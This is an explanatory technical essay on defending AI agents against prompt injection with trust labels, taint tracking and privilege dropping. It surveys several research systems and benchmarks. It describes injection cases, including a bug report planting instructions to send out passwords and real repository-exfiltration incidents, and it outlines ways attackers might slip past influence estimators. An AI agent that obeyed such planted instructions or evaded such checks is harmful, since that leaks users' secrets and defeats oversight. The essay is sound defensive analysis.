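# Graded trust signals for AI agents: showing the cost of an action instead of only allowing or blocking it

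## Why an agent's next action depends on what it has already read

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task by calling tools in a loop. The tools are ordinary software functions, such as opening a web page, searching a mailbox, editing a file or sending a message. Each request to run one is a tool call. Developers who give an agent real powers often add a policy checker (called a "reference monitor" in the security literature), a program that examines each tool call before it runs and returns a verdict, in the simplest case allow or deny.

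A graded signal can replace or supplement a simple allow-or-block verdict. It shows the agent how much an action would reduce later trust or privileges, or raise later risk, either on a scale of more than two levels or by describing what would follow. Actions have these consequences because what an agent reads during a run affects everything it does afterwards, and some of that text comes from strangers.

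### The agent loop

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes the basic agent loop. The software around the model sends it the conversation so far and a description of each available tool and its parameters. The model then produces text. If the text is an answer, the run ends. If it is structured as a tool call, the software parses out the tool's name and arguments. The model cannot run the tool itself, so the policy checker can examine the call before the software runs it.

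When a tool call is allowed, the software runs the tool, appends the result to the conversation as text, and sends the whole conversation back to the model. If the call is denied, the developer chooses what the model gets instead of a result: a bare error, a reason, or perhaps a notice of what the model could still do.

A web page that the agent opened at step 2 is normally still part of its input at step 20. The software tags each message by origin (developer, user, model or tool), but then joins all the messages into one long string. Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026) point out in *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* that only text markers separate the developer's instructions from a stranger's web page in that string. The model processes both through the same mechanism.

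### Prompt injection

Prompt injection exploits this dependence. An attacker plants text in material the agent will read, to make the agent follow the attacker's instructions instead of the user's. The attacker only needs a place to leave the text and doesn't need access to the agent. For instance, a job applicant can instruct a recruiter's screening model to approve their CV by hiding a sentence in it.

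The name "prompt injection" invites comparison with SQL injection, an old attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Programmers largely solved SQL injection by sending the command and the data to the database separately, so that the database never treats data as a command. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, written in December 2025 by David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, warns against expecting a similar fix for prompt injection. A language model has no separate channel for data. It predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from all the text so far, and although developers can try to teach it which parts are instructions, the technology has no such distinction built in. David C calls such a model an "inherently confusable deputy". In security, a confused deputy is a program with high privileges that someone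 with lower privileges gets to act on their behalf.

Training does help models resist injections. Hofer and colleagues ran an automated search for effective injections against several models. It succeeded in 45.2% of attempts against Qwen3-4B, a small open model, and in about 5% against GPT-5, which newer models have since overtaken. But someone who can post on a public page can usually post more than four times, and with just four independent attempts per case, at least one succeeded against GPT-5 in 30% of cases.

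David C therefore recommends limiting what the system can do after it has read something, and passes on a rule from an exchange between two developers on X. Under this rule, when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's, so an agent reading a stranger's email could do only what the stranger is allowed to do.

### One agent, two bug reports

A software company might run an agent that triages bug reports from a public page where anyone can submit one. The agent can read the reports, read private company files, edit the code repository and send email. The last two are consequential actions, meaning tool calls that change something or send data out. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) builds a very similar agent to demonstrate its defences.

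A maintainer asks the agent to deal with the new reports. The first describes a crash in the export function whenever a file name contains an accent. The agent reads the company's private design notes on the export code, fixes the faulty line and emails the maintainer a short summary.

Another report looks much the same, except that its last paragraph addresses the agent. It falsely claims that a maintainer has approved a diagnostic procedure in which the agent opens the password file, loosens a setting in the build script, and sends the passwords to the address below. If the model takes this paragraph for an instruction, each tool call that follows is well formed and uses permissions the agent really has. No one could tell from the calls alone that the agent is now acting for whoever filed the report.

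In less than a year, attacks of this kind went from demonstration to real incident. Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) showed a planted issue (GitHub's word for a bug report or request) leading an agent to copy details from private repositories, including a salary, into a public one. The user had only asked the agent to look at the open issues. In July 2026, Levi's *GitLost* showed the same result with GitHub's own agent service, despite GitHub's guardrails against it. A real attack took place between these two demonstrations. According to AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680*, an unknown actor reportedly used prompt injection against the issue-triage agent of Cline, a maker of coding tools, as one step towards stealing the credentials for publishing its software. On 17 February 2026, an unauthorised version of Cline's command-line tool was released to the public and stayed available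 for about eight hours, The Hacker News (2026) reported. It installed an extra program that Cline described as harmless.

Suppose the bug-report company installs a policy checker that works with labels. A label is a tag on data, or on the agent's whole context, that records its trust level, meaning how far the software trusts it, and who may read it. Once the agent reads a public bug report, its run counts as untrusted from then on. The checker blocks every consequential action in an untrusted run.

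| Step | Honest report | Report with an injected instruction | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reads the report | Reads the report | allow |
| 2 | Reads the private design notes | Reads the password file | allow |
| 3 | Corrects the export code | Loosens the build setting | deny |
| 4 | Emails a summary to the maintainer | Emails the passwords to an outsider | deny |

The verdicts are the same in both runs, so the rule stops the attack but also stops the agent from doing its job. The checker works this way by design, and its guarantee holds because it ignores what the report says and how the model interprets it. If the checker tried to judge whether a report was honest, a dishonest report could mislead it, just as it could mislead the model.

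A finer rule can allow step 4. The checker can compare an email's recipients with the people allowed to read its contents, which would let the maintainer receive the bug report and the design notes but stop the outsider from receiving the passwords. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) uses a rule of this sort for tools that send data out. Step 3 can't be allowed this way, because an edit to the code is dangerous when an untrusted person may have prompted it, and after step 1 that could be anyone. Microsoft lists this among the known limitations of its own release: once an untrusted issue enters the context, the rest of the run stays untrusted unless the developer explicitly removes it.

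But before step 1, the agent could still do everything. The checker could have returned a more useful answer than "allow" at that point: *you may read this, but you will then be unable to edit the repository.* An agent with that information could finish its pending edits first, leave the report for a separate run, or ask a person for endorsement, which is an outside decision to treat this particular text as trusted. The case for graded signals depends on whether models do plan this way when warned, and whether such a warning can safely replace a block.

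### What "graded" can mean

People use the word for three different properties, and a system can have any one of them without the others.

GitHub Next's *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering* describes five trust levels for content in GitHub's service for running agents on code repositories. The highest is "merged", for changes already accepted into the main code. Next come "approved", "unapproved" and "none", for people of decreasing standing in the project, and the lowest is "blocked". The developer picks a minimum level, and GitHub filters out anything below it before the agent sees it, so each item is either shown or hidden despite the five levels. The default minimum for public repositories is "approved", which would hide most of the public's bug reports from a triage agent. GitHub's *Example* of an automated maintenance workflow lowers the minimum to "unapproved"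 so that the agent has outside reports to work on.

A system can also grade the consequence by responding to a doubtful action with something milder than refusal. Microsoft's framework labels sources only as trusted or untrusted, but a developer can set it to request human approval when a violation occurs. GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) includes "Stage and vet all writes" among its design principles, so a change that the agent proposes is inspected before it takes effect. In FIDES, which Costa and colleagues built and on which Microsoft's framework is based, the consequence can come later. FIDES can hide untrusted text from the model, and the agent may still choose to read it, but its context then becomes untrusted and it is permitted fewer actions afterward.

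The remaining sense concerns what the model gets to know. In FIDES the price exists, but the model that does the planning has no knowledge of the rules behind it. Kolluri and colleagues, several of whom also worked on FIDES, changed that in an agent they call Prudentia. They annotated each tool's description with the rule that governs it, kept the agent informed of its context's current label, and gave it worked examples of what revealing hidden text does to later actions. The trust levels remained two and the enforcement underneath stayed as it was. What changed was that the agent could see a refusal coming. (Prudentia can also ask the user to endorse a piece of text, which FIDES could not.)

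A graded signal, in the sense used here, has to inform the agent. A scale with fifty levels makes no difference to an agent's plans if the agent learns of it only through refusals.

### Signals and enforcement

A signal is text in the model's context. The model may follow it, misread it or ignore it, and an attacker who can put text in the same context may persuade the model to disregard it. Enforcement is code that runs outside the model, so it applies however the model interprets the context. Microsoft describes the model as choosing what to do and the framework as controlling which actions are allowed.

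*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) surveys 21 agent systems in commercial use as of April 2026. Fourteen let users write policies, but these are typically plain-language files that the model reads and applies to itself. Wang, Li and Tian consider this no better than asking the agent to promise to behave. That seems a little harsh, since a capable model follows such policies most of the time, but a successful prompt injection makes it violate them. None of the 21 systems offered trust labels to users. Microsoft released its label-based checker as an experimental feature the following month.

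Costa and colleagues found that FIDES, with suitable policies switched on, stopped every injection attack in their test suite. With the policy checks off, every design they tried let practical attacks through, including FIDES, even though it hides untrusted text from the model by default. Keeping track of trust therefore gives no protection until some program acts on the record. This is not quite a test of trust signals, because nobody had told the models about the labels.

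A signal is safer alongside a block than in place of one. If Prudentia's model fails to use the cost information it has, the block wastes some of its work but keeps the repository safe. Without the block, the same failure would let the attacker's edit through. Human approval is also meant to block unsafe actions, but it stops doing so when users set their agents to "Always Allow" and stop watching, as Invariant Labs noted many do.

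### How researchers keep score

Studies in this field often report two numbers. Task success, which many papers call "utility", is the share of the user's tasks that the agent completes correctly. Attack success rate is the share of test attacks in which the agent does what the attacker wanted. Neither means much alone, since an agent that refuses everything has an attack success rate of zero but completes no tasks.

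The usual source of both is *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a simulated environment covering office work, Slack messaging, travel booking and banking. It began with 97 user tasks and 629 security cases, each of which pairs a user's task with an attacker's goal planted in data the agent is likely to read. By 2026 it had more than 900 such cases. After each run, ordinary code checks the simulated mailbox or bank account to see whether the email was sent or the money moved. Using code instead of a language model as judge is sensible, because an injection that fools the agent might also fool the model judging it. The benchmark reports task success without an attack, task success under attack (counting only runs free of harmful side effects) and attack success rate.

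*StepGuard* (2026) still uses AgentDojo to test a safety filter, alongside a newer benchmark, AgentDyn, which has longer tasks, some of them on GitHub. AgentDyn also includes helpful third-party instructions, which matter for a triage agent because genuine bug reports often include commands to run to reproduce the fault. An agent that ignores every instruction in a report will therefore triage badly.

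In published comparisons on AgentDojo, strict checkers appear to lower task success by up to 30%. Kolluri and colleagues point out that these comparisons allow the protected agent no human approvals, while the unprotected agent acts as if a person had approved everything it did. Part of the apparent reduction from blocking therefore comes from working without supervision.

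## Taint tracking: computing how far trust has fallen

The checker in the bug-report example recorded only whether the agent had read anything untrusted during each run. Taint tracking produces this kind of record. The software attaches a label, which programmers call taint, to each input and copies it to everything the agent derives from that input, so a patch or an email carries the labels of all the text used to produce it.

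### Labels and the rule for combining them

A label, in full, is a pair (R, t). R is the set of people who may read the data, and t is its trust level, a number that is higher when the sources are more reliable. When an agent combines two pieces of data, only people who may read both may read the result, and the result is only as reliable as the weaker source:

(R₁, t₁) combined with (R₂, t₂) = (R₁ ∩ R₂, min(t₁, t₂))

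The sign ∩ means "the people in both sets". The agent's context also has a label, and after each read the software combines that label with the label of the new text.

In this convention, labels fall as the agent reads. Some papers reverse the order, which doesn't change the calculation. Costa and colleagues, for instance, put public, trusted data at the bottom, so a context's label moves up when it takes in a stranger's email.

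Suppose the company uses three trust levels: 2 for text by staff, 1 for text by contractors and 0 for text that anyone could have written. The staff are Ana, Ben and Chloe, and Dev is a contractor. Ben asks the agent to fix the export bug. His request starts the run at (everyone, 2), and the agent then makes four reads.

| Read | Label of the text | Label of the context afterwards |
|---|---|---|
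| 1. Private design notes | Ana, Ben, Chloe; 2 | Ana, Ben, Chloe; 2 |
| 2. Dev's test log | Ben, Chloe, Dev; 1 | Ben, Chloe; 1 |
| 3. Public bug report | everyone; 0 | Ben, Chloe; 0 |
| 4. Release checklist | Ana, Ben, Chloe; 2 | Ben, Chloe; 0 |

After read 2, the agent can no longer email Ana about the export code. She is allowed to read the design notes, but anything the agent writes now might draw on a test log she isn't allowed to see. After read 3, the trust level is 0, and a rule that reserves code edits for higher levels blocks the fix. Read 4 brings in good text, but the trust level stays at 0 because the minimum of 0 and 2 is 0.

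The order of the reads doesn't change the final label, but it greatly affects what the agent can do along the way. An agent that opens the bug report first spends the whole run at level 0, while the agent in the table could still have edited code after read 1 and perhaps after read 2.

### Why a label only falls

Intersecting two sets never adds a reader, and taking a minimum never raises a level. Further reading can therefore only lower a context's label or leave it unchanged. Raising the label takes a decision from outside the rule. A decision to raise the trust level is called endorsement, and a decision to let more people see the data is called declassification.

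Each fall removes at least one reader or one trust level. With n possible readers and k trust levels, a label can fall at most n + k − 1 times before it reaches the bottom, where nobody may read the data and its trust is the lowest possible. If the outside public counts as one reader, the example has five readers and three trust levels, so its label can fall at most seven times. It fell three times over the four reads.

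With only two trust levels, as in FIDES, trust can fall only once. After reading its first page written by a stranger, the agent loses every action that depends on trust. Reading a hundred more lowers trust no further, even though each page gives an attacker another chance. Scores that sum risk over a session do count those later pages. A system that tells an agent how far a read will lower trust has to compute the drop from the current label, and late in a long run the drop will often be zero.

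### Denning's lattice

The algebra comes from Denning's 1976 paper, *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow*. Denning started with a set of security classes, a relation that defines which classes' information may flow into which others, and an operator that gives the class of combined data. She showed that if these meet a few consistency requirements, they form a lattice, an ordering in which any two classes have a single lowest class above both. One requirement is that if data may move from A to B and from B to C, it must also be allowed to move from A to C, since otherwise two permitted steps would add up to a forbidden one.

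The combined class must also be the closest one into which both inputs may flow. In terms of trust, this is the highest label that is no higher than either input's. Intersection and minimum give that label, so the rule takes away no more than the two labels require. Denning also assumed that any practical system has a finite set of classes, and the limit on the number of falls depends on this assumption.

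One of her examples was a simple scale from unclassified to top secret, and another used sets of categories such as medical, financial and criminal records. She pointed out that the two can be combined into a richer lattice, and the pair (R, t) is a lattice of this kind. She was concerned with secrecy, but the same structure works for trust.

Denning noted that a program can reveal a value without copying it, which she called an implicit flow. Suppose b is not zero before the line "if a = 0 then b := 0" runs. Anyone who looks at b afterwards learns whether a was zero, even if the assignment never ran. Similarly, a bug report can determine whether an agent sends an email, even if the email contains none of the report's text. Costa and colleagues' formal guarantee of secrecy covers only the data that an agent puts into its tool calls, so an outsider who can see which calls the agent makes may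 still infer something private. They argue that closing this gap would mean forbidding nearly every publicly visible action after the agent reads private data.

### How FIDES hides text from the planner

In an ordinary program, a tracker can follow data from one variable to the next, but a language model has no such code to follow. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) describes passing labels through a model as an open problem, and for now the only safe assumption is that the output depends on every input. FIDES makes this assumption, so it gives each model reply the combined label of the whole conversation. It gives each tool result the combined label of the call and all the data the tool read.

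To keep the first untrusted result from permanently lowering the context's label, FIDES compares that label with the label of each field in a tool result. If a field would lower the context's label, FIDES stores the field in a variable and gives the planner (the model that chooses the tool calls) only the variable's name, so the context's label doesn't change. For a bug report, the planner might see the date, which the server wrote, and a placeholder for the body.

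The planner can put the placeholder into a later tool call, and the software fills in the real text just before the call runs. So an agent can forward three emails to a colleague on Slack without reading them. The message contains untrusted text, but the agent chose to send it, and chose the recipient, in a trusted context.

To summarise the emails, the planner can call a second model that has no tools, give it the variable and a question, and receive the answer in a new variable. A malicious email can still spoil the summary, for instance by making it empty, but the email cannot reach the planner this way.

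When the next step depends on what the text contains, the planner has to read it. It does this by inspecting a variable, which adds the variable's contents to the planner's context and lowers the context's label. The software could calculate the exact drop in trust in advance by combining the context's label with the variable's, since it already has both.

FIDES also lets the planner learn about untrusted data with less loss of trust, by restricting the second model's answer to yes or no, or to a short list of options. The label records that restriction, so a developer may let the agent act on a yes or no from an untrusted source, because the answer carries at most one bit of information. The triage agent could ask whether the report describes a crash in the export function and inspect only the answer.

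Restricted answers are less safe than they look. Combining two yes-or-no labels gives another yes-or-no label, even though ten such answers together can single out one of 1,024 options. One answer is also enough for an attacker when "yes" means "publish the release". Costa and colleagues did not test restricted answers because few of the benchmark's tasks needed them.

### What FIDES achieved on AgentDojo

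Costa and colleagues ran AgentDojo with GPT-4o, using an attack in which the planted text names the tools to call. Against a plain agent, 152 attacks succeeded, not counting cases that the benchmark scored incorrectly. Against FIDES with its policy checks off, 21 succeeded, because the planner could still open a poisoned variable and obey it. Tool Filter, a defence in which the model first discards the tools that a task doesn't need, let 20 through. The policy checks stopped every attack on both FIDES and the plain agent. One stripped-down design, which had variables but no way to look inside them, let no attacks through even without the checks, although the paper's summary states that every design let some through.

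The price appears in the share of tasks that the agent completed when nobody was attacking it, in per cent:

| Agent (GPT-4o) | Office work | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, no checks | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
| Plain, with checks | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
| FIDES, with checks | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |

The average scores are about 84 without checks, 42 with checks, and 50 with checks and variables, so variables recovered roughly a fifth of the points lost to the checks. They lowered the travel score, since many of the travel tools accept untrusted contexts anyway and the variables repeatedly confused GPT-4o. With o1, an early reasoning model, FIDES beat the plain checked agent by 16 points, compared with 8 points with GPT-4o, and its travel score rose from 41 to 68. Both models date from 2024, and current ones would presumably lose fewer points by confusing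 variable names.

Some of the failures were intended. Several banking tasks tell the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which is what an attacker would want it to do with an untrusted file. Others were avoidable. In one Slack task, the user had already named the channel, but the planner fetched the list of channels anyway, which lowered its trust level. In another case, the planner changed a password after a suspicious transaction, as the user had asked. The change was allowed because the planner had judged the transaction by its large amount, a trusted field, and never opened the untrusted description. So whether a task succeeds can depend on which fields the planner happens to open.

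Microsoft's version, released on 20 May 2026 in Agent Framework 1.3.0, replaces the set of readers with three grades: public, private and user identity. By default, it hides every untrusted result in a variable and sends it to the second model for processing, but a developer can turn this off and rely on the checks alone.

In this release, a tool that the developer forgets to label counts as trusted and public, which is a worrying default. The combination rule depends on the labels it starts from, so one missing label on a web search tool would keep the whole run at full trust even as it took in text from strangers. Microsoft has asked users whether the default should be untrusted instead. It is also considering labels that decay when the software condenses a long conversation. That would be convenient, but a summary by a model that has read a stranger's text derives from that text, and a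 planted instruction could survive in it.

### One untrusted sentence marks everything after it

After read 3 in the example, everything the agent writes has trust level 0, even a spelling correction in the design notes that has nothing to do with the bug report. This is called over-tainting. *Sightline* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses the older term "label creep", and *GIF* (Štorek, Holzer and colleagues, 2026) uses "taint explosion".

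The cautious assumption that a model uses all of its input is usually right for a single call. Xu and colleagues collected prompts from places where open-source programs call a language model, covering 2,103 families of code repositories, and ran them on four small open models. Between 12% and 14% of the inputs left no visible trace in the output, so the assumption was right about seven times in eight. It causes more trouble over a long agent run, where a bug report may matter a great deal for one step and not at all for the next thirty, yet all thirty inherit its label under the combination rule.

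### Estimating how much a text mattered

The obvious remedy is to identify which inputs influenced an output and pass on only their labels. Siddiqui and colleagues proposed a way to do this in 2024. As Costa and colleagues describe it, an analysis picks out the messages that influenced the model's reply, and the model then rewrites the reply with only those messages in its context. The new reply can carry a higher label because the discarded text was absent when the model wrote it. If the analysis picks the wrong messages, the reply may get worse, but its label is still largely justified. The discarded text may still have affected which messages were selected, which is a gap of the kind Denning described.

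Later systems mostly skip the second reply and trust the estimate. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* suggests soft labels, which would record how much information an output carries about each source. Štorek and colleagues built something close to this, called GIF. It makes tiny changes to the numbers that represent a passage inside the model and calculates how much the probabilities of the next token change. The result is in bits. In their example, a CV contains an instruction to recommend the candidate at a salary of $200,000. The instruction contributed 82 bits to the model's recommendation, compared with 27 bits from the employer's hiring criteria.

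GIF has a machine-checked proof that it does not underestimate the influence of sufficiently small changes, but an attacker can make large ones. Xu and colleagues illustrate the problem with a model that chooses between two answers with scores 20u and 0, where u stands for the content of some passage. At u = 1 the model is almost certain of the first answer, and a slight change to u has almost no effect (the measured sensitivity is about four in a hundred million). At u = −1 it chooses the second. A local measurement therefore puts the passage's influence near zero, even though the passage completely determines the answer.

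They prove a similar result for attention, the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier text. Replacing a passage that receives almost no attention can still flip the answer. A weak signal of either kind therefore doesn't prove that a text had no influence. Very confident answers aren't rare, either. In their data, one in five outputs of Qwen3-8B left less than 1% of the probability for all other tokens combined.

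#### NeuroTaint

*Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen and colleagues, 2026) estimates influence after a run has ended. Its auditor, NeuroTaint, searches the log for traces of an untrusted source in each consequential action. It first looks for a unique string that it added to the source, then for shared wording, then for similar meaning, both in the whole text and piece by piece. NeuroTaint uses hand-set thresholds, such as 0.15 for shared wording and 0.60 for similar meaning.

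A report can also change what the agent does without any of its words appearing in the agent's call. In such cases, a language model compares the real history with a version in which neutral text replaces the untrusted source, and judges whether the agent would have made the same call. It also gives a confidence between 0 and 1, but Cai and colleagues warn that this number is self-reported and is not a calibrated probability.

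They tested NeuroTaint on 400 scenarios across 20 agent frameworks. In 200 of them, by design, untrusted content reached or steered a consequential action. NeuroTaint missed 13 of these and raised 16 false alarms, while their version of FIDES missed 92 and raised 106. The FIDES false alarms illustrate over-tainting, since an untrusted source and a consequential action in the same run were usually enough to trigger one.

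The misses are less convincing as evidence against labels. When the combination rule is applied to the whole context, it cannot miss a flow within a session. Forty of the 92 misses come from four frameworks on which the FIDES baseline never raised an alarm, which looks like a problem with how the baseline was connected to those frameworks. Other missed flows passed through stored memory from one session to the next, where labels are lost unless the software saves them with the data.

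In ten of NeuroTaint's 13 misses, repeated paraphrasing or passing through memory had weakened the signal until it fell below the threshold. An attacker could try to cause this deliberately. Because the audit comes after the run, it can't stop an action or warn the agent beforehand.

#### Isotope

The code repository *Isotope* computes a graded score while the model is running. Each token starts with a share of 1 for its own source, such as the user or a particular document. A model processes text in layers, and in each layer attention mixes information from earlier positions into the current one. Isotope mixes the shares in the same proportions:

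new share = (1 − α) × old share + α × weighted average of the shares at the attended positions

α is the measured fraction that attention contributes in that layer. Isotope divides the untrusted share by the sum of the untrusted and user shares at the token where the model picks a tool. A money transfer fails the check if the result is above 0.35.

On seven tasks set aside for tuning, harmless actions scored about 0.07 with untrusted text in the context, and the attacker's actions scored 0.54 to 0.62. The body of a harmless email scored 0.55 to 0.60 because the user had asked the agent to quote a document. Isotope therefore checks the choice of tool and arguments such as the recipient, but not message bodies. This division is sensible and resembles what FIDES does with variables.

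The repository compares this with boolean taint, where any link through attention passes on the full taint. The comparison used Qwen2.5-1.5B, a very small model, and 26 hand-written tasks, 16 with an injection and 10 without. The results are easier to judge as counts than as rates.

| Rule | Attacks that succeeded (of 16) | Harmless tasks completed (of 10) | User's goal met despite an attack (of 16) |
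|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 7 | 10 | 9 |
| Check on arguments, outside the model | 1 | 8 | 11 |
| Graded taint | 0 | 9 | 8 |
| Boolean taint | 0 | 2 | 6 |

Graded and boolean taint differ widely on harmless tasks, nine against two, because boolean marks spread to everything within a few layers. The table supports few other conclusions. Graded taint beats the outside check by only one attack and one harmless task, and does worse when an attack is under way. Zero successes in 16 tries would be compatible with a true success rate of up to 17% even if the tasks were a random sample of real attacks, which they aren't. The totals also include the seven tasks on which the author tuned the thresholds.

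Nobody tried to attack Isotope with knowledge of how it works. The repository lists this as a limitation and describes Isotope as a prototype. Isotope is best read as a demonstration, in one small model, that a graded score can separate cases that a boolean mark treats as the same.

### What an estimate gives up

If the original labels are right, the combination rule can set the context's trust level too low but never too high, whatever the attacker writes. An estimate of influence can also set the level too high. When it misses an influence, the agent gets back powers that it should have lost.

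Xu and colleagues' tool, Sightline, controls how often real influences are missed. It scores each input from the pattern of attention it receives. To set the threshold, they collect many inputs that did influence an output and pick a score that only a chosen fraction of them, say 1%, fall below. If new cases resemble the collected ones, the tool will miss about 1% of real influences on average. At that setting, it cleared 44% to 66% of the inputs that had no influence. In a replay of attacked AgentDojo runs with a looser target of 5%, it removed half of the unnecessary labels, and a policy like that of FIDES still blocked all 34 of the attackers' calls.

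These are the best results of any estimator here, but they do not establish a bound. The 1% is an average over cases like those in the collection, and an attacker will try to produce a case unlike them. An attacker who finds a phrasing that the tool misses can use it every time. AgentDojo's standard injections provide little evidence about such attacks, because nobody wrote them to evade Sightline.

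An estimate also allows trust to rise again after it has fallen. The score for the next action may be lower or higher than for the last, so an agent that has lost a permission may regain it two steps later. This is more accurate if the estimate is right, but a patient attacker can spread an instruction over several steps and wait for a low score, whereas waiting gains nothing under the combination rule.

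Starting from better labels can reduce over-tainting without estimating anything. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* mentions signed documentation and code changes from authenticated maintainers as candidates for more lenient treatment. A signature would let the company's agent read Dev's test log at level 1 with some confidence that Dev sent it, but it would not show whether Dev had pasted a stranger's error message into the log.

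## Privilege dropping: what the agent can no longer do

Lowering a label has no effect until a rule ties the label to permissions. Operating systems have had such rules since the 1970s, and their designers ran into several of the problems that agent developers now face.

### Biba's low-water-mark rule

In 1977, Ken Biba proposed policies for protecting important files from corruption. They give every program and file an integrity level, which corresponds to the trust level used here. Under his strict integrity policy, a program may read only files at its own level or above. Under his low-water-mark policy, it may read anything, but its level drops to that of the least reliable file it has read, and it may change only files at or below its current level. Strict integrity blocks the risky read, while the low-water-mark policy permits it and blocks some later writes. According to Young in *Modeling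 Integrity*, only strict integrity had much lasting influence, and people who speak of "the Biba model" usually mean the strict policy.

The combination rule for labels takes the minimum when an agent reads something, which is the low-water-mark rule applied to the agent's context. Biba recognized the rule's main drawback, which is that a program can block its own work by reading something that cuts off its access to files it needs. The only way to recover is to restart the program.

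### LOMAC and self-revocation

*LOMAC* (Fraser, 2001) describes an add-on that brought the low-water-mark rule to Linux. It has two levels. System programs and configuration files are high, while downloads and ordinary users' files are low. A high program that reads a low file or receives anything from the network drops to low permanently, and any program it starts afterwards is low too. This applies even to programs running as root, the normally unrestricted administrator account.

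LOMAC can't distinguish a program that has read bad data and still works properly from one that an attacker has taken over, so it demotes both. The checker in the bug-report example treats honest and dishonest reports alike because it can't distinguish them either.

The rule would have broken Linux if LOMAC had applied it without exceptions. The system log, for instance, is a high file that records messages from low programs. LOMAC therefore exempts a short list of trusted programs from demotion, including the one that administrators use to log in remotely. An attacker who takes over an exempt program at the high level can do as much damage as if LOMAC were absent. LOMAC also includes a tool that lets an administrator, in effect, endorse a low file by copying it into the high area, presumably after checking it by hand.

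With these exceptions, LOMAC caused users little trouble. Fraser once reinstalled it on the workstation of his laboratory's chief scientist and forgot to tell him. The scientist, who was using the machine only lightly at the time, found out 11 days later when Fraser mentioned it.

Early prototypes had been more noticeable. In the mailing-list post *LWM (Was RFC: Requirements...)*, Fraser (2000) describes a common command that lists the running programs and pipes the list to a second program for display. The first program read some low system information, dropped to low, and could no longer write to the high pipe between them, so the screen stayed empty. Fraser solved this by treating all the programs in one job as a unit, so that they drop together.

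Sze, Mital and Sekar (2014), in *Towards more usable information flow policies for contemporary operating systems*, call it self-revocation when a program's level drops and the system then denies it access to a file it already has open. Most programs cope well when the system refuses to open a file, but they aren't prepared for a refusal halfway through writing one. Some crash, and others leave a corrupted file behind.

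*Self-revocation Free Downgrading (SRFD)*, from the Secure Systems Lab at Stony Brook University, describes a system that tracks which demotions would cut a program off from its own work. To prevent this, the system refuses to open the low file instead of blocking the later write. The program gets an error it can handle and finishes its output, but it never reads the low file.

### Dropping rights voluntarily

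A Unix program can also give up rights before anything goes wrong. A web server traditionally starts as root, because only root may open the standard web port, and then switches to an ordinary account before it handles any requests. Someone who later takes over the server gets only that account's rights.

The operating system OpenBSD offers a finer version of this, called pledge. According to the manual page *PLEDGE(2)*, pledge divides the system's functions into about three dozen groups, and a program declares which ones it will need from then on. A program that has already opened all its files might keep basic input and output and give up the network. It can give up more groups later, but it can't get any back. If it tries to use a group it gave up, the system usually kills it, although the programmer can choose to have the system return an error instead.

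Pledge relies on a forecast of what the program will need, whereas the low-water-mark rule responds to what the program has read. A triage agent that only has to fix the code could make a similar forecast and give up email before it opens a report. This only removes rights that the task doesn't need, so the agent would still have the editing tool, which an attacker could exploit to get a harmful code edit.

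Dropped rights can also return through another program. If a pledged program is allowed to start another program and has set no limits for it, the new one starts without restrictions "and hopefully makes a new pledge soon", according to the manual. Similarly, an agent that delegates work to a second agent would have to pass on its own restrictions.

### Clearance in LIO

Programmers can limit how far a label may move. *Flexible Dynamic Information Flow Control in Haskell* (Stefan, Russo and colleagues, 2011) presents LIO, a Haskell library that gives running code a floating label, which changes with what the code reads, and a clearance, which the label may not pass. Labels fall here, so a clearance is a floor. If the software company set a floor of trust level 1, the agent could read the contractor's test log but not the public bug report, and it would always keep every tool that needs level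 1. GitHub's minimum level for content, which hides less trusted items from the agent, works much like a clearance.

LIO can also run part of a computation separately. Stefan, Russo and colleagues explain in *Flexible Dynamic Information Flow Control in the Presence of Exceptions* that the label may change during the separate part, but LIO restores it afterwards and returns the result sealed. The label changes for the main computation only if the main computation opens the result. FIDES does something very similar with its variables and its second model.

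A violation in LIO raises an exception, and the program can catch it and continue. In the formal algorithm by Costa and colleagues, a failed check aborts the whole run. Stefan and colleagues consider recovery essential for real applications, but the failure of a check can itself reveal something secret. LIO therefore keeps an exception from escaping the separate part of the program where it occurred.

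### The two standard policies for tool calls

Costa and colleagues give two basic policies for agents. Both are conditions on labels. For an agent that doesn't hide text in variables, every argument of a tool call carries the label of the context, (R, t), so the policies come down to this:

- A consequential action requires t ≥ m, where m is the lowest trust level that the developer accepts for that tool.
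- Sending data to a group of people C requires C ⊆ R, which means that everyone in C must be allowed to read the data.

Costa and colleagues use only two trust levels, so their first condition simply requires a trusted context.

The second condition alone doesn't prevent prompt injection. Planted text can still make the agent send something misleading, but only to people allowed to see everything in its context. The first condition alone would let private data leave the company, but only if the agent's context was trusted when it decided to send the data, so the checker can treat the disclosure as intentional. A tool that must meet both conditions has the strongest protection but is also the first to become unusable.

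Costa and colleagues treat the agent's answer to its own user as inconsequential, so neither condition applies to it. The agent can still report what it found, however far its label has fallen.

In the earlier example, Ben asked the agent to fix the export bug, and the agent made four reads. Suppose changing the build settings requires level 2, editing ordinary code requires level 1, and sending email only has to meet the condition on readers.

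| After | Context label | Change build settings | Edit code | Email Ana | Email Ben or Chloe | Email an outsider |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ben's request | everyone; 2 | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| 1. Design notes | Ana, Ben, Chloe; 2 | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |
| 2. Dev's test log | Ben, Chloe; 1 | no | yes | no | yes | no |
| 3. Public bug report | Ben, Chloe; 0 | no | no | no | yes | no |
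| 4. Release checklist | Ben, Chloe; 0 | no | no | no | yes | no |

After all four reads, the agent can still use its read-only tools and answer Ben. It can also still email Ben or Chloe, which leaves a small opening for an attack. After read 3, a planted instruction could make the agent email Chloe that a maintainer has approved something dangerous. The developer could close this opening by requiring level 1 for email too, but the agent would then have no consequential action left.

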